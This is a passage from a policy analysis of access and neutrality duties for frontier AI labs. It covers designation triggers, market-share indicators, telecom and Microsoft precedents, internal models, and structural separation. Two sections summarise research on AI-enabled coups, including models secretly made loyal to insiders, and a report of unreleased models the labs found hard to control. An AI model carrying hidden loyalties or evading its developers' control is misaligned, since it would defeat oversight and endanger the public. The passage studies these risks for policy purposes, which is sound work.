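The third criterion, discrimination, has a more basic problem, because a duty of equal treatment would begin only after the provider had treated someone unequally. Besanson and Celani's earlier paper instead required dependence, a sustained lead over close substitutes and expansion into products that compete with customers. Besanson's later version replaces the lead with discrimination. The evidence would come from audits, but providers would have to cooperate with audits only after designation. A regulator would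 need the power to test providers before designating them, or the trigger could turn out like the 1985 railway rule.

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a Senate bill that did not become law, relied mainly on size. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department would have jointly designated platforms. Under the version that a Senate committee approved in 2022, a platform had to meet three conditions:

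- It had at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 monthly business users in the United States.
- It had a billion monthly users worldwide, or its owner had a market value or annual American sales above $550 billion.
- It was a "critical trading partner", able to restrict a business's access to its customers or to a tool it needed to serve them.

Designation lasted seven years, though a platform could ask to be released earlier. The third condition fits Windsurf's problem well, but the second would have excluded Anthropic, which investors valued at $61.5 billion in March 2025, three months before it cut off Windsurf's access. OpenAI came closer to qualifying, since ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. But the number of people who use ChatGPT is a poor measure of how much a coding tool needs OpenAI's API.

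Ramzanali and Rajan reject designation in favour of a rule for every foundation model provider. They argue that in a fast-moving industry even a short lead can turn into lasting control, especially if models become better than people at improving models. This is a good reason for a fast trigger, and their rule would have protected Windsurf from the start, but it does not justify giving the same duties to OpenAI and a lab that has never held a lead. Companies would also fight over how the sector is defined, as internet providers did for two decades over whether broadband was a telecommunications service.

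### How reliable are the indicators?

Any narrower trigger needs evidence about particular companies. Five indicators come up repeatedly, and all of them can mislead.

| Indicator | Lag | How someone could manipulate it | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of API revenue | Months, if it comes from yearly surveys | The lab moves sales into its own applications or bundles | A popular lab whose customers could easily leave |
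| Capability lead in months | Long after a breakthrough | The lab withholds a model from tests or trains it for the benchmark | A lead in a skill that few customers need |
| Switching cost | Months, because it needs surveys or trials | Customers exaggerate, or the lab shortens its contracts | A product that is hard to move but whose maker has no reason to leave |
| Dependence of downstream firms | Days, if toolmakers report their usage | A toolmaker sends everything to one lab to gain protection | A toolmaker that simply prefers one model |
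| Measured quality gap | One to several weeks | The lab gives the auditor's accounts better service | A temporary shortage or a more efficient connection |

Revenue share is the easiest measure to understand, but a lab's share may fall because it is shutting out rivals. If the lab cuts off independent toolmakers and their users move to its own coding agent, its API revenue falls. A regulator could correct for this by also counting the value of model use inside the lab's own products.

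The estimates also disagree. Ramzanali and Rajan put Anthropic's share of API spending in 2025 at 40%, while Besanson gives 32% as its share of usage, and both figures come from Menlo Ventures. Besanson warns that analytics services can differ by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on the same quantity, so a lab with 30% in one report might have 45% in another. Revenue figures also depend on accounting, because a lab can book all the revenue from sales through a cloud company or only the part it keeps. A law should require labs to report their sales confidentially under a single definition, rather than rely on an investor's survey.

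A capability lead seems more relevant than market share, but it is slow to show up in measurements. One method measures how long ago the leader reached its closest competitor's current level. This figure does not change on the day the leader releases a much better model, because it still depends on the leader's older model. Epoch AI avoided this problem by comparing Claude Mythos Preview with a trend, but the result depends on how one draws the trend line.

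Dependence is closer to what matters, and the best evidence of it is what customers do when something goes wrong. If a model is unavailable for an afternoon and most of a toolmaker's users carry on with another one, the toolmaker does not depend on it much. Besanson similarly suggests studying how many developers leave after a lab changes its API terms. Neither method relies on toolmakers' own accounts, although a short outage is weaker evidence than a permanent cut-off would be.

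Quality gaps are the quickest to detect and the most likely to raise false alarms. Suppose an auditor applies Besanson and Celani's 15% threshold to five measures in four regions every week, and each comparison has a 1% probability of crossing it by chance. If the comparisons are independent, the auditor will raise at least one false alarm in 18% of weeks, and about ten false alarms a year. An alarm like this is a good reason to ask a lab for its records, but not to impose a duty for several years.

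### A trigger with separate on and off levels

If the same number switches a duty on and off, a company near that number can move in and out of the duty every year. Engineers avoid this in thermostats by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. The following illustration, with invented rules, does something similar with market share:

1. **On:** a lab's share of business API spending is 40% or more at a yearly reading. The duty starts on the following 1 April.
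2. **Off:** the share is below 30% at the latest reading, once the minimum duration has passed.
3. **Minimum duration:** two years.
4. **Expiry:** four years after the start, unless a regulator finds that the lab still has at least 40%.

The 40% level follows the European Commission's view that a firm with a market share below that is generally unlikely to be dominant. The shares are Menlo's estimates, and Menlo may not have measured exactly the same thing throughout the series.

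| Reading | OpenAI | Anthropic | Result from the following 1 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 50% | 12% | OpenAI's duty starts |
| End of 2024 | 34% | 24% | OpenAI's duty continues |
| End of 2025 | 27% | 40% | OpenAI's duty ends and Anthropic's starts |
| November 2026 | 31% | 55% | OpenAI stays free and Anthropic's duty continues |

The gap between the two levels helps keep the duty stable. With a single level of 30% and no minimum duration, OpenAI's duty would have ended in April 2026 and returned a year later. With a single level of 40%, it would have ended in April 2025, after only one year, which is little time for a startup to build a business on guaranteed access. The minimum duration also stops a lab from escaping the duty through a brief dip in sales.

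But in two cases the trigger missed the lab that was withdrawing supply. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf in June 2025, the duty applied only to OpenAI. When OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would stop supplying Cursor, the duty applied only to Anthropic. Better data would not fix this, because neither lab had a 40% share in the last reading before its decision. A customer can depend heavily on a lab that is not the market leader, particularly if it has built its product around that lab's model.

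A duty that switched on at 20% and off at 10% would have covered both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's would have started in April 2025, two months before the cut-off, and OpenAI's would have been in force since 2024. Google, with 21% at the end of 2025, would have come under the duty in April 2026. At these levels, the trigger is close to Ramzanali and Rajan's sector-wide rule with an exemption added for small labs.

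Lawmakers could therefore use both sets of levels. The lower ones seem right for duties that place little burden on an honest lab, such as giving notice before a cut-off and treating similar customers alike. Before imposing regular audits or price controls, a regulator could require a 40% share and evidence that customers could not easily leave, because these duties are more burdensome and do more damage if they fall on the wrong company.

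The expiry date matters most for the heavier duties. The railway rule renewed orders automatically unless the incumbent acted, which suits customers but can preserve a duty that nobody needs. Under automatic expiry, the regulator must act to keep the duty, and a lab may wait for it to lapse. The lab has less reason to wait if the regulator must begin its review a year before the expiry date and the duty continues until the review is complete, for up to a fixed limit of perhaps six months past that date. Without that limit, a slow regulator could keep a temporary duty in force indefinitely.

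## What earlier access duties did to competition and investment

A trigger decides when an access duty applies, but whether the duty is worth having depends on what happens afterwards. The usual case for access duties has four premises:

1. Rivals will enter a market once they can rent the bottleneck.
2. The owner will keep investing even though it has to share.
3. A regulator can hold the owner to fair terms.
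4. Entrants will in time build enough of their own to do without the owner.

Governments have imposed such duties on telephone companies and on Microsoft, so there is evidence about each premise, though almost none of it comes from experiments that isolate the duties' effects.

### American telephone companies after 1996

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 brought in rivals quickly. By the FCC's counts, competitors to the old local monopolies had about 4% of telephone lines at the end of 1999, 13% at the end of 2002 and more than 18% at the end of 2004. But they owned the wires for only about a quarter of those lines. For most of the others, they leased the old monopoly's loop and switch together and supplied little beyond branding, billing and customer service.

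Many of the companies that did invest in equipment ran out of money. NorthPoint, Rhythms and Covad had all put their own broadband equipment in the incumbents' exchanges, and all three filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Investors had stopped funding them after technology shares crashed. The entrants also blamed obstruction by the incumbents, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The FCC dropped most unbundling duties for broadband in 2003, and in 2005 it gave competitors a year to stop leasing switches for household customers. AT&T, by then one of the largest renters, had already stopped looking for new residential customers. SBC bought it in 2005, and Verizon bought MCI soon afterwards, so the two best-known entrants became part of the incumbents they had been challenging.

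Supporters of unbundling had expected entrants to climb a "ladder of investment", renting everything at first and building their own networks once they had customers. Few American entrants built much of their own, partly because the rules were scaled back before the idea could be fully tested, and partly because cheap access to a complete service gave them little reason to build.

A startup that puts its own interface on a rented AI model is in much the same position as those telephone companies. It can enter the market within weeks, it depends on investors' patience, and its supplier sells a competing product. But it can usually rent models from several labs, an advantage the telephone companies lacked because most homes had only one telephone wire.

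### British broadband

British entrants moved further toward using their own equipment. They could resell BT's broadband under their own brand (bitstream access), or they could unbundle an exchange, which meant spending about £100,000 on equipment there and taking control of their customers' lines. *Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014) tracks all 5,587 British exchanges from the end of 2005 to the end of 2009.

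| Share of broadband customers | End of 2005 | End of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| BT | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Entrants reselling BT's service | 41.0% | 15.3% |
| Entrants with their own equipment | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| Cable | 30.8% | 22.4% |

By 2009, about 85% of telephone lines were within reach of at least one entrant with its own equipment. The size an exchange needed to attract a first entrant fell from about 29,000 lines in 2005 to about 11,000 in 2009.

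To find out whether unbundling brought more people online, Nardotto and colleagues compared the change in broadband adoption at each exchange after entry with the national trend. Unbundling added about 2.5 percentage points to the share of lines with broadband at first, but the effect shrank every quarter and turned negative. A second method, which accounted for entrants choosing the most promising exchanges, gave a gain of 1.7 points at the end of 2007 and a loss of 4.2 points two years later. They conclude that unbundling made people adopt broadband sooner without changing how many eventually did, which is a generous interpretation given the 4.2-point loss.

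The gain from unbundling was in quality. In nearly a million speed tests from 2009, customers of the unbundling entrants had connections 18.6% faster than BT's, after adjusting for distance from the exchange and time of day. Customers of resellers had connections 16.9% slower than BT's. Some people alleged that BT was deliberately slowing resellers' lines, which it could not do to entrants that managed their own. BT's own service was no faster where entrants had arrived, so these tests show no sign that competition pushed BT to improve.

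Nardotto and colleagues had no data on prices, so they could not judge whether customers were better off overall. Exchanges without unbundling still had regulated bitstream access, so the study compares a deeper form of access with a shallower one. It cannot show what would have happened with neither.

A model API is closer to bitstream than to unbundling, because the lab controls speed, limits and features. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has something like an unbundled line. Fine-tuning and reserved capacity fall between the two. If the British pattern carries over, a duty that covered fine-tuning and reserved capacity would improve the quality of independent tools more than one that covered only the standard API.

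### Investment across Europe

The Supreme Court warned in *Trinko* that forced sharing discourages investment. In *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, Grajek and Röller (2012) looked for this effect in more than 70 telephone companies in 20 EU countries between 1997 and 2006. They scored each country by how many of five access rules it had adopted, including full unbundling and bitstream access, and measured investment by changes in the value of companies' physical assets.

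Simply comparing access rules with investment could mislead, because regulators may tighten the rules after an incumbent has invested. Grajek and Röller therefore predicted each country's rules from factors that should not directly affect its companies' investment, such as the rules in similar countries and the governing parties' attitude to European integration. With this correction, they found that stricter access rules reduced incumbents' investment and raised entrants' total investment, although each entrant invested less. Without it, they found no significant effect on either group.

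They put the overall loss at €16.4 billion, almost 23% of the existing infrastructure. That estimate is probably much too high. The model uses logarithms, and a change in a logarithm is close to a percentage change only when it is small. The changes here are large. A rise of 0.96 multiplies entrants' assets by e^0.96, or 2.61, an increase of 161% rather than 96%. The table shows both readings for a country with average assets and a tightening of the rules about as large as western Europe's between 1997 and 2002.

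| | Average assets | Change in logarithm | As published | Converted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | €2.35 billion | −0.47 | −47%, or −€1.10 billion | −37%, or −€0.88 billion |
| All entrants | €0.46 billion | +0.96 | +96%, or +€0.44 billion | +161%, or +€0.75 billion |
| Net effect per country | | | −€0.66 billion | −€0.13 billion |
| Net effect in 25 countries | | | −€16.4 billion | About −€3 billion |

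There are other reasons for caution. The measure of assets includes land and buildings, so an incumbent that sold its offices would appear to be cutting its network. The main estimates rest on 110 observations, and the effect on entrants is only weakly significant. In slides with the same title, Grajek and Röller (2011) disclosed that Deutsche Telekom, Germany's incumbent, had "initiated and supported" the paper. (A research chair sponsored by Orange, an entrant in Britain but the former monopolist in France, helped fund the British study.)

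Other research is mixed. Grajek and Röller cite case studies of five countries, including the United States and Britain, in which Hausman and Sidak concluded that unbundling failed to encourage investment by incumbents or entrants. Grajek and Röller also cite an American study in which low access prices were associated with more investment by incumbents. On balance, broad access rules probably made incumbents somewhat more cautious about investing, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

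Grajek and Röller's most useful finding for AI may be that regulators gave entrants easier access after incumbents had invested more. An AI lab would also worry that success will bring an access duty. That worry discourages investment, but competition partly offsets the effect. A European telecom incumbent could slow its spending and keep most of its customers, whereas a lab that did so would soon lose business to OpenAI or Google. Competition helps least when a lab is far ahead of everyone else, and that lab is also the most likely to be under a duty.

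### Bell's patents

In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its equipment maker. AT&T's group of companies, the Bell System, provided most American telephone service and bought nearly all of its equipment from Western Electric. The Defense Department, which relied on the group's research arm, Bell Labs, lobbied against a breakup. Under a 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all of its existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3% of all US patents in force.

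Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In a working-paper version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) matched 4,533 Bell patents with some 70,000 others of the same year, technology and earlier popularity, and counted how often later patents by other companies cited each group. Between 1955 and 1960, citations to Bell's patents rose by 17% relative to the comparison group. The increase was 32% among young, small firms and individual inventors, and about 6% among everyone else. Four large companies that already had rights to Bell's patents did not cite them more, which suggests that free licensing caused the increase.

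Telecommunications accounted for 42% of the patents but hardly any of the gain. Manufacturers could now copy Bell's telephone technology, but they had almost nobody to sell to, and one witness told Congress that a licence without a market was "rather a useless thing". Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones.

Citations are an imperfect measure, since a cited patent may never lead to a product. The decree's mild effect on Bell's own research is also a poor guide to how an AI lab would react, because Bell was a regulated monopoly whose permitted profits rose with its investment. It kept research spending at about 0.5% of operating revenue. Even so, it looked for ways around the decree. From early 1955, its pending patents began taking longer to be issued than other companies' did, apparently because any patent issued after the settlement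 could still earn royalties.

A lab that had to license its technology might likewise hold back a release until the duty ended. Access to a model should help most in fields where the lab has no product of its own, such as software for hospitals or law firms. It will help a rival assistant much less if the lab or its partner also decides which assistant people find on their phones.

### Supervising Microsoft

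Separate orders in the United States and Europe required Microsoft to explain to competitors how Windows computers communicate with its servers. The American settlement, which a court approved in 2002, relied on a committee of technical experts who tested Microsoft's documentation and kept finding gaps. The settlement was due to expire in 2007, but the court extended it until May 2011.

The European Commission relied more on fines. It ordered disclosure in 2004 and fined Microsoft €497 million. It added €280.5 million in 2006 because the information was still incomplete, and €899 million in 2008 because Microsoft had charged too much for it. A court later cut the 2008 fine to €860 million. Under this pressure Microsoft reduced its price for the information, without patent rights, to a single payment of €10,000. The developers of Samba, free software that lets other servers work with Windows,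 then obtained the information. In 2012 they released a version that could replace Microsoft's directory server, which manages the users and computers on an office network.

Regulators got the terms enforced, and the European order helped produce a working substitute eight years after the Commission issued it. Neither order ended Microsoft's lead in desktop operating systems or office servers, though nobody knows how much stronger the company would have become without the orders.

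Documenting interfaces would be easier for AI labs, which already publish manuals for their APIs, than it was for Microsoft, which had to write down protocols it had never meant outsiders to use. But the Windows protocols stayed useful for a decade, far longer than an AI model does.

### DISH as a fourth mobile carrier

In 2019 the US Justice Department allowed T-Mobile to buy Sprint, which reduced the number of national mobile carriers from four to three. The approval was conditional on DISH, a satellite television company, becoming the fourth carrier. DISH paid $1.4 billion for Sprint's prepaid brand, Boost, which had about nine million customers. It also got the right to use T-Mobile's network for seven years while it built its own.

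The two companies soon disagreed over T-Mobile's plan to switch off the older Sprint network, which many Boost customers' phones still needed. DISH accused T-Mobile of switching it off early to drive those customers away, while T-Mobile said it had given ample notice. The access agreement did not stop T-Mobile from retiring the technology that DISH was renting.

DISH did build a network, and said in 2023 that it covered 70% of the population. In early 2024, Lawrence still listed it as a fourth network in many places. But Boost had shrunk to about seven million customers by the end of that year. In August 2025, DISH's parent company, EchoStar, agreed to sell AT&T a large part of its radio spectrum for about $23 billion and to run Boost mainly on AT&T's network. DISH had been expected to move to its own network, but under this deal it would rely long term on a different carrier's.

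DISH faced unusual difficulties, including heavy debts and a brand whose customers switch carriers readily. But its basic problem was that it had to spend billions to match rivals that kept improving, while paying one of them for access. An AI startup that rented Claude for its tools while training its own frontier model would face the same problem. Labs retire old models much faster than carriers retire networks, so an access duty would also need to cover replacement models.

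### Equal access after the AT&T breakup

Regulators opened part of the telephone equipment market before the Bell System was broken up. In its *Carterfone* decision of 1968, the FCC ended AT&T's ban on attaching other companies' devices to its lines, and a standard telephone socket followed. Lawrence reports that the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and that the change led to the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem. *Carterfone* gave manufacturers a way to reach households, which the 1956 decree had not done, but they still could not reach Bell's local companies, the largest buyers.

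The breakup of AT&T changed where its local telephone companies bought their equipment. In 1984 AT&T gave up those companies but kept its long-distance business and its equipment maker, Western Electric. The local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% in 1986.

The settlement also imposed an access duty on the local companies, which had to connect every long-distance carrier on terms equal in type, quality and price to AT&T's. Separation alone would not have produced equal access, because the local exchanges were built around AT&T. MCI customers had to dial a string of extra digits, while AT&T customers dialled only 1 and the number. Under equal access, customers chose a carrier in advance and dialled the same way whichever they chose. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to roughly half by the mid-1990s.

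Equal access worked partly because the separated local companies were barred from selling long-distance service across their regions, so they had no such service of their own to favour. It also helped that MCI and Sprint needed only the last few miles of AT&T's old network. They could afford to build their own long-distance networks, and they built them.

Innovation also appears to have benefited. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) found in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* that American patenting related to telecommunications rose by 19% because companies outside the Bell System patented more. Bell's successors patented less but produced as many top inventions as before. This is one case, and technology was changing fast at the time. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) warns that there is little evidence on breakups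 in general and that their costs can be enormous.

### When the premises hold

The premise that access duties bring in new competitors is the best supported of the four. Rivals entered wherever they could rent access at a workable price. But thousands of companies already build on AI models without any such duty, so a duty would mainly have to keep them in business, and the American bankruptcies show that a right of access alone cannot do that.

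Studies of countries that imposed many rules on former monopolies give some support to the fear that owners will stop investing. None of these studies tested a lighter rule that let the owner keep its normal price and only forbade it to discriminate.

Regulators enforced access terms, but slowly, and most easily where they did not have to monitor the owner constantly. British entrants ran their own lines, and the American local companies had no long-distance business to protect. Regulators would have neither advantage with an AI lab that runs the model and sells a competing tool. Separating models from applications would leave the lab with no competing tool to protect, and an equal-access rule could accompany the separation, as in 1984.

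Entrants became independent when the bottleneck was a small part of what they needed and they could pay for the rest. MCI and Sprint succeeded, British broadband companies partly succeeded, and DISH, which had to duplicate an entire national network, failed. A company that makes a coding tool can reasonably hope to own its interface, its customer relationships and the software that lets it switch between models, and a few years of guaranteed access could give it time to build them. The same duty probably would not produce a new frontier lab, just as access did not turn DISH into the independent carrier the Justice Department expected.

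## How far access limits the power of the company that grants it

When people call AI "concentrated", they may mean that a market has few competitors, or that many businesses depend on something one company controls. An access duty can bring in competitors while also making more businesses dependent on the company that grants access.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's own coding tool has 60% of users and independent tools have 40%. Only half of the independent tools' users rely on the lab's model, because toolmakers that fear being cut off also buy from other labs. A law then guarantees toolmakers access to the lab's model on equal terms. The independent tools grow to 60% of users, but their makers now feel safe building around the lab's model, so 80% of their users rely on it.

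| Share of all users | Before the duty | After the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's own tool | 60% | 40% |
| Independent tools running on the lab's model | 20% | 48% |
| Independent tools running on other models | 20% | 12% |
| Total relying on the lab's model | 80% | 88% |

An authority that looked only at coding tools would see a more competitive market, even though the lab's decisions would affect more people than before. This happens only if toolmakers drop their other suppliers. If only half of the independents' users still relied on the lab's model, the total share of users relying on it would fall to 70%. A ban on penalising customers who use several models, as in Ramzanali and Rajan's draft, would make that better outcome more likely.

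Having several models to choose from may not prevent dependence either. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that competing models may all rely on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform. He argues that market power can turn into "private governance", in which a company's contracts and technical decisions work like rules for people who cannot negotiate them. He thinks the danger to people's rights is greatest when four conditions coincide:

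1. People need the service to take part in economic or social life.
2. The provider is hard to replace.
3. It makes its decisions opaquely.
4. Nobody can get an effective review of them.

These conditions come from a review of other research, and Marciniak did not test them, but they are still a useful checklist. An access duty with published terms and a complaints procedure would improve the third and fourth conditions for toolmakers. It would do little to improve the second and could make it worse.

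### The case that access limits power

A company that can cut off a customer has some influence over everything that customer does. After June 2025, any startup built on Claude had a reason to hesitate before negotiating with OpenAI. If the supplier had an enforceable duty to provide access, a startup could sell itself to a competing lab, criticise the supplier or lobby for laws it opposes without losing access. The supplier would lose that influence even if no new competitor appeared.

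Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make a more ambitious argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They describe three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The heads of an AI project could secretly make its systems loyal to themselves. And a few insiders could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. To prevent exclusive access, they recommend that AI projects share their most capable systems with multiple stakeholders.

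An ordinary access duty would only partly limit the power of the company that grants access. A group about to seize power is unlikely to keep serving its opponents just because the law requires it. Access helps most when recipients can use it beforehand to do something with lasting effect. A hospital that has used a model to repair its software stays better protected after the company withdraws the model, but an investigator who needs the model during the crisis can no longer use it. Who receives access also matters, because legislatures, courts and outside auditors are probably more useful checks on the company than coding startups are.

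Wide access could also make secret loyalties more dangerous, because a hidden loyalty in one model would spread to every business that built on it. So Davidson and colleagues also recommend that models be audited for such loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Using several providers protects a government better than guaranteed access to one, because no single company could then disable or corrupt all of those systems at once.

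Access may also help customers become strong enough to resist their supplier, as MCI did in long-distance telephony. A company whose coding tool has millions of users could threaten to move them to another lab's model. That would limit what any one lab can demand, but the company would still be buying from one of a few labs.

### What the company keeps

A lab with a duty of equal treatment still decides what its model will do, when to change it and when to retire it. It can make a change that hurts Windsurf and Cursor, as long as it treats them equally. It could legally train its model to refuse all security testing, and every independent security tool built on that model would lose that function the same day. Congress could not easily fix this, because an access law is most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it does not regulate the model's answers.

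Customers also never get the model itself. A company that builds tools on the model buys answers one request at a time, and cannot keep or resell the model as a factory could a machine it had bought. Sitaraman observes that utilities usually sell services, which people cannot trade, and that this gives the provider social and economic power.

The lab's income may hardly fall. Suppose it earns $25 a month from each user of its own tool and $10 from each user of an independent tool that runs on its model. With the shares in the table, its income per 100 users falls from $1,700 to $1,480, or 13%, although its own tool loses a third of its share. If cheaper or better tools made the whole market 15% larger, the lab would earn as much as before. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that a few AI companies will gain outsized political influence through their wealth, and also influence the information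 people see. An access duty that leaves these companies' income intact does little to limit the political influence they gain through wealth.

### Models that labs keep for themselves

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, including one about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

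The proposed neutrality rule would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*, the rule would bind providers that offer an API to outsiders, and an internal model has no outside customers whose treatment a regulator could compare. An auditor could send thousands of matched requests through Claude Code and Anthropic's API and find equal treatment, while Anthropic used a stronger internal model to write the next version of Claude Code. Competitors would see only that Claude Code was improving faster than their own tools.

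The gap between internal and public models is not in itself evidence of foreclosure. Mills's sources said the labs were struggling to make the unreleased models safe enough and had found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. But a company can have both safety and commercial reasons to hold a model back, and an access duty adds a commercial reason.

Some people favor keeping the strongest models inside the labs and letting outsiders benefit through finished products for business, science and mathematics. This might make the models harder for criminals to misuse, but it would also give the labs the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about and leave toolmakers with weaker models to build on. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for how it uses models itself.

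A law could require a lab to sell any model that it uses for its own commercial work. That would close much of the gap between the models labs use and those they sell, but it would also force labs to release models they may not be able to control. A safer rule would require labs to report what their internal models can do and who uses them, and to let several independent institutions test them under supervision. However, each additional person with access would make a leak more likely, and governments would need to hire scarce experts. The rule would protect the public from secret abuse but do little for competition, because toolmakers would gain almost nothing from it.

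### Separation and open weights

Structural separation is easier to enforce than equal treatment, as Narechania and Sitaraman argue, because a company either runs the forbidden business or it doesn't. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress from Seattle, published a plan for it on 1 October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that her National AI Charter Act would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It would also ban cross-equity stakes, interlocking boards and exclusive bundling. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jayapal said Amazon Web Services would have to choose one business and divest the other. The plan is a framework, not yet a bill, and does not define "AI company".

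Jayapal's split would stop Amazon from favouring its own models in its own cloud. It probably would not have helped Windsurf, because Claude and Claude Code both seem to count as AI systems, so Anthropic could have kept both. The split could also make frontier models harder to finance, because a ban on cross-equity stakes could force Amazon and Google to sell their shares in Anthropic.

Separating models from applications would reduce a lab's control over toolmakers much more. A lab that could not sell its own coding agent could make money from its best model only by selling access to it, so it would have less reason to keep that model to itself. But it would come under more pressure to release a model that its staff considered unsafe. Customers would also lose the labs' coding agents, which most of them now prefer.

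Lawmakers can require both separation and access. Ramzanali's plan for cloud computing combines structural separation with neutrality and interoperability, according to Vanderbilt University's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

Open weights remove more of the owner's control than either remedy because a lab cannot take back a downloaded copy. But this also means the lab cannot stop a criminal from using the model, and people can train away its safeguards. A lab that had to publish every model would also struggle to recover its costs. A law could allow a delay of, say, a year before publication, which would give the lab time to earn some money from the model and defenders time to prepare. However, the owner would still have sole control of its newest and most capable model.

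### The power an access duty gives to government

Under a law requiring access, someone has to decide when a lab may refuse a customer and who gets scarce computing capacity. An official with that authority could threaten a lab with an unfavourable ruling unless it dropped a customer the government disliked. The White House has already influenced who gets new models without such a law.

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that regulators could use bottlenecks to stop people from misusing AI, for example by licensing everyone who uses a cloud or a model. A licensing requirement that keeps a criminal from using any leading model could also exclude a journalist or an opposition party.

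Jayapal's charters would give the government still more control. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could order a company to shut its systems down. These powers might be valuable in an emergency, but they would also let a government threaten the existence of every large lab. Davidson and colleagues include political and military leaders among those who might use AI to seize power, so moving control from a company to officials does not remove that danger.

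Sitaraman lists limiting oligarchy among the aims of utility law, but he notes that some critics attribute all of it to regulatory capture, because businesses can benefit from regulation. A large lab might well prefer rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

The risk of misuse is smaller if no single official controls the duty. A law could let customers sue a lab directly, require the regulator to publish its reasons, and let courts overturn its decisions quickly. Jayapal proposes that a bipartisan council of state attorneys general advise her new authority, but the council could not stop the authority from abusing its powers. Each extra check takes time, and Windsurf went without direct access for about six weeks. The law could require a lab to keep supplying the customer until appeals are over, but the lab would then also have to supply customers whose complaints are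 weak.

### Competition and the money a state can share

If access duties make AI markets more competitive, they may reduce the profits that a government could tax and share. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how productive AI would have to be to fund $12,000 a year for every American adult, a total of about 11% of GDP. He assumes that costs take 60% of gross AI income and that the government captures 14.5% of the rest, or 5.8% of the gross. In a perfectly competitive market, AI would need to be 5.6 times as productive as today's automation at the tasks machines can take over to fund these payments.

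With fewer companies, high prices create extra profit for the government to tax. If *m* companies of equal size share the market, Nayebi's central assumptions imply:

Required productivity = 5.6 × (1 − 0.53/*m*)^0.66

| Number of AI companies | Extra profit as a share of output | Required productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.4 times |
| 2 | 50% | 4.6 times |
| 3 | 33% | 4.9 times |
| 10 | 10% | 5.4 times |
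| Perfect competition | 0% | 5.6 times |

Most of the change comes from the first few competitors. The model exaggerates the size of the change, because a monopolist's extra profit could not equal the output of the whole economy, but the direction is more believable. Nayebi stresses that this result concerns public finance and is not an argument for monopoly, since it leaves out consumer prices, innovation and democratic accountability.

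An access duty would probably have a smaller effect than a new frontier lab. Some of the dominant lab's profit would go to toolmakers, which also pay tax, and some to customers through lower prices, which a government cannot tax as easily. Nayebi's figures also suggest that capturing a larger share of AI income would be a better way for the government to raise money than protecting a monopoly. If it captured a third instead of today's 14.5%, the required productivity would fall to 3.2 times even with perfect competition, slightly below the figure for a monopoly at today's rate.

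To raise more public revenue from AI, Nayebi suggests royalties on scarce computing, licensing fees, public stakes in AI infrastructure or stricter enforcement against tax avoidance. A public stake in a dominant lab would create a conflict of interest, because the government would profit when the lab overcharged toolmakers, and a government regulator would judge the toolmakers' complaints. A general tax on company profits would create less of a conflict, since toolmakers would pay it too.
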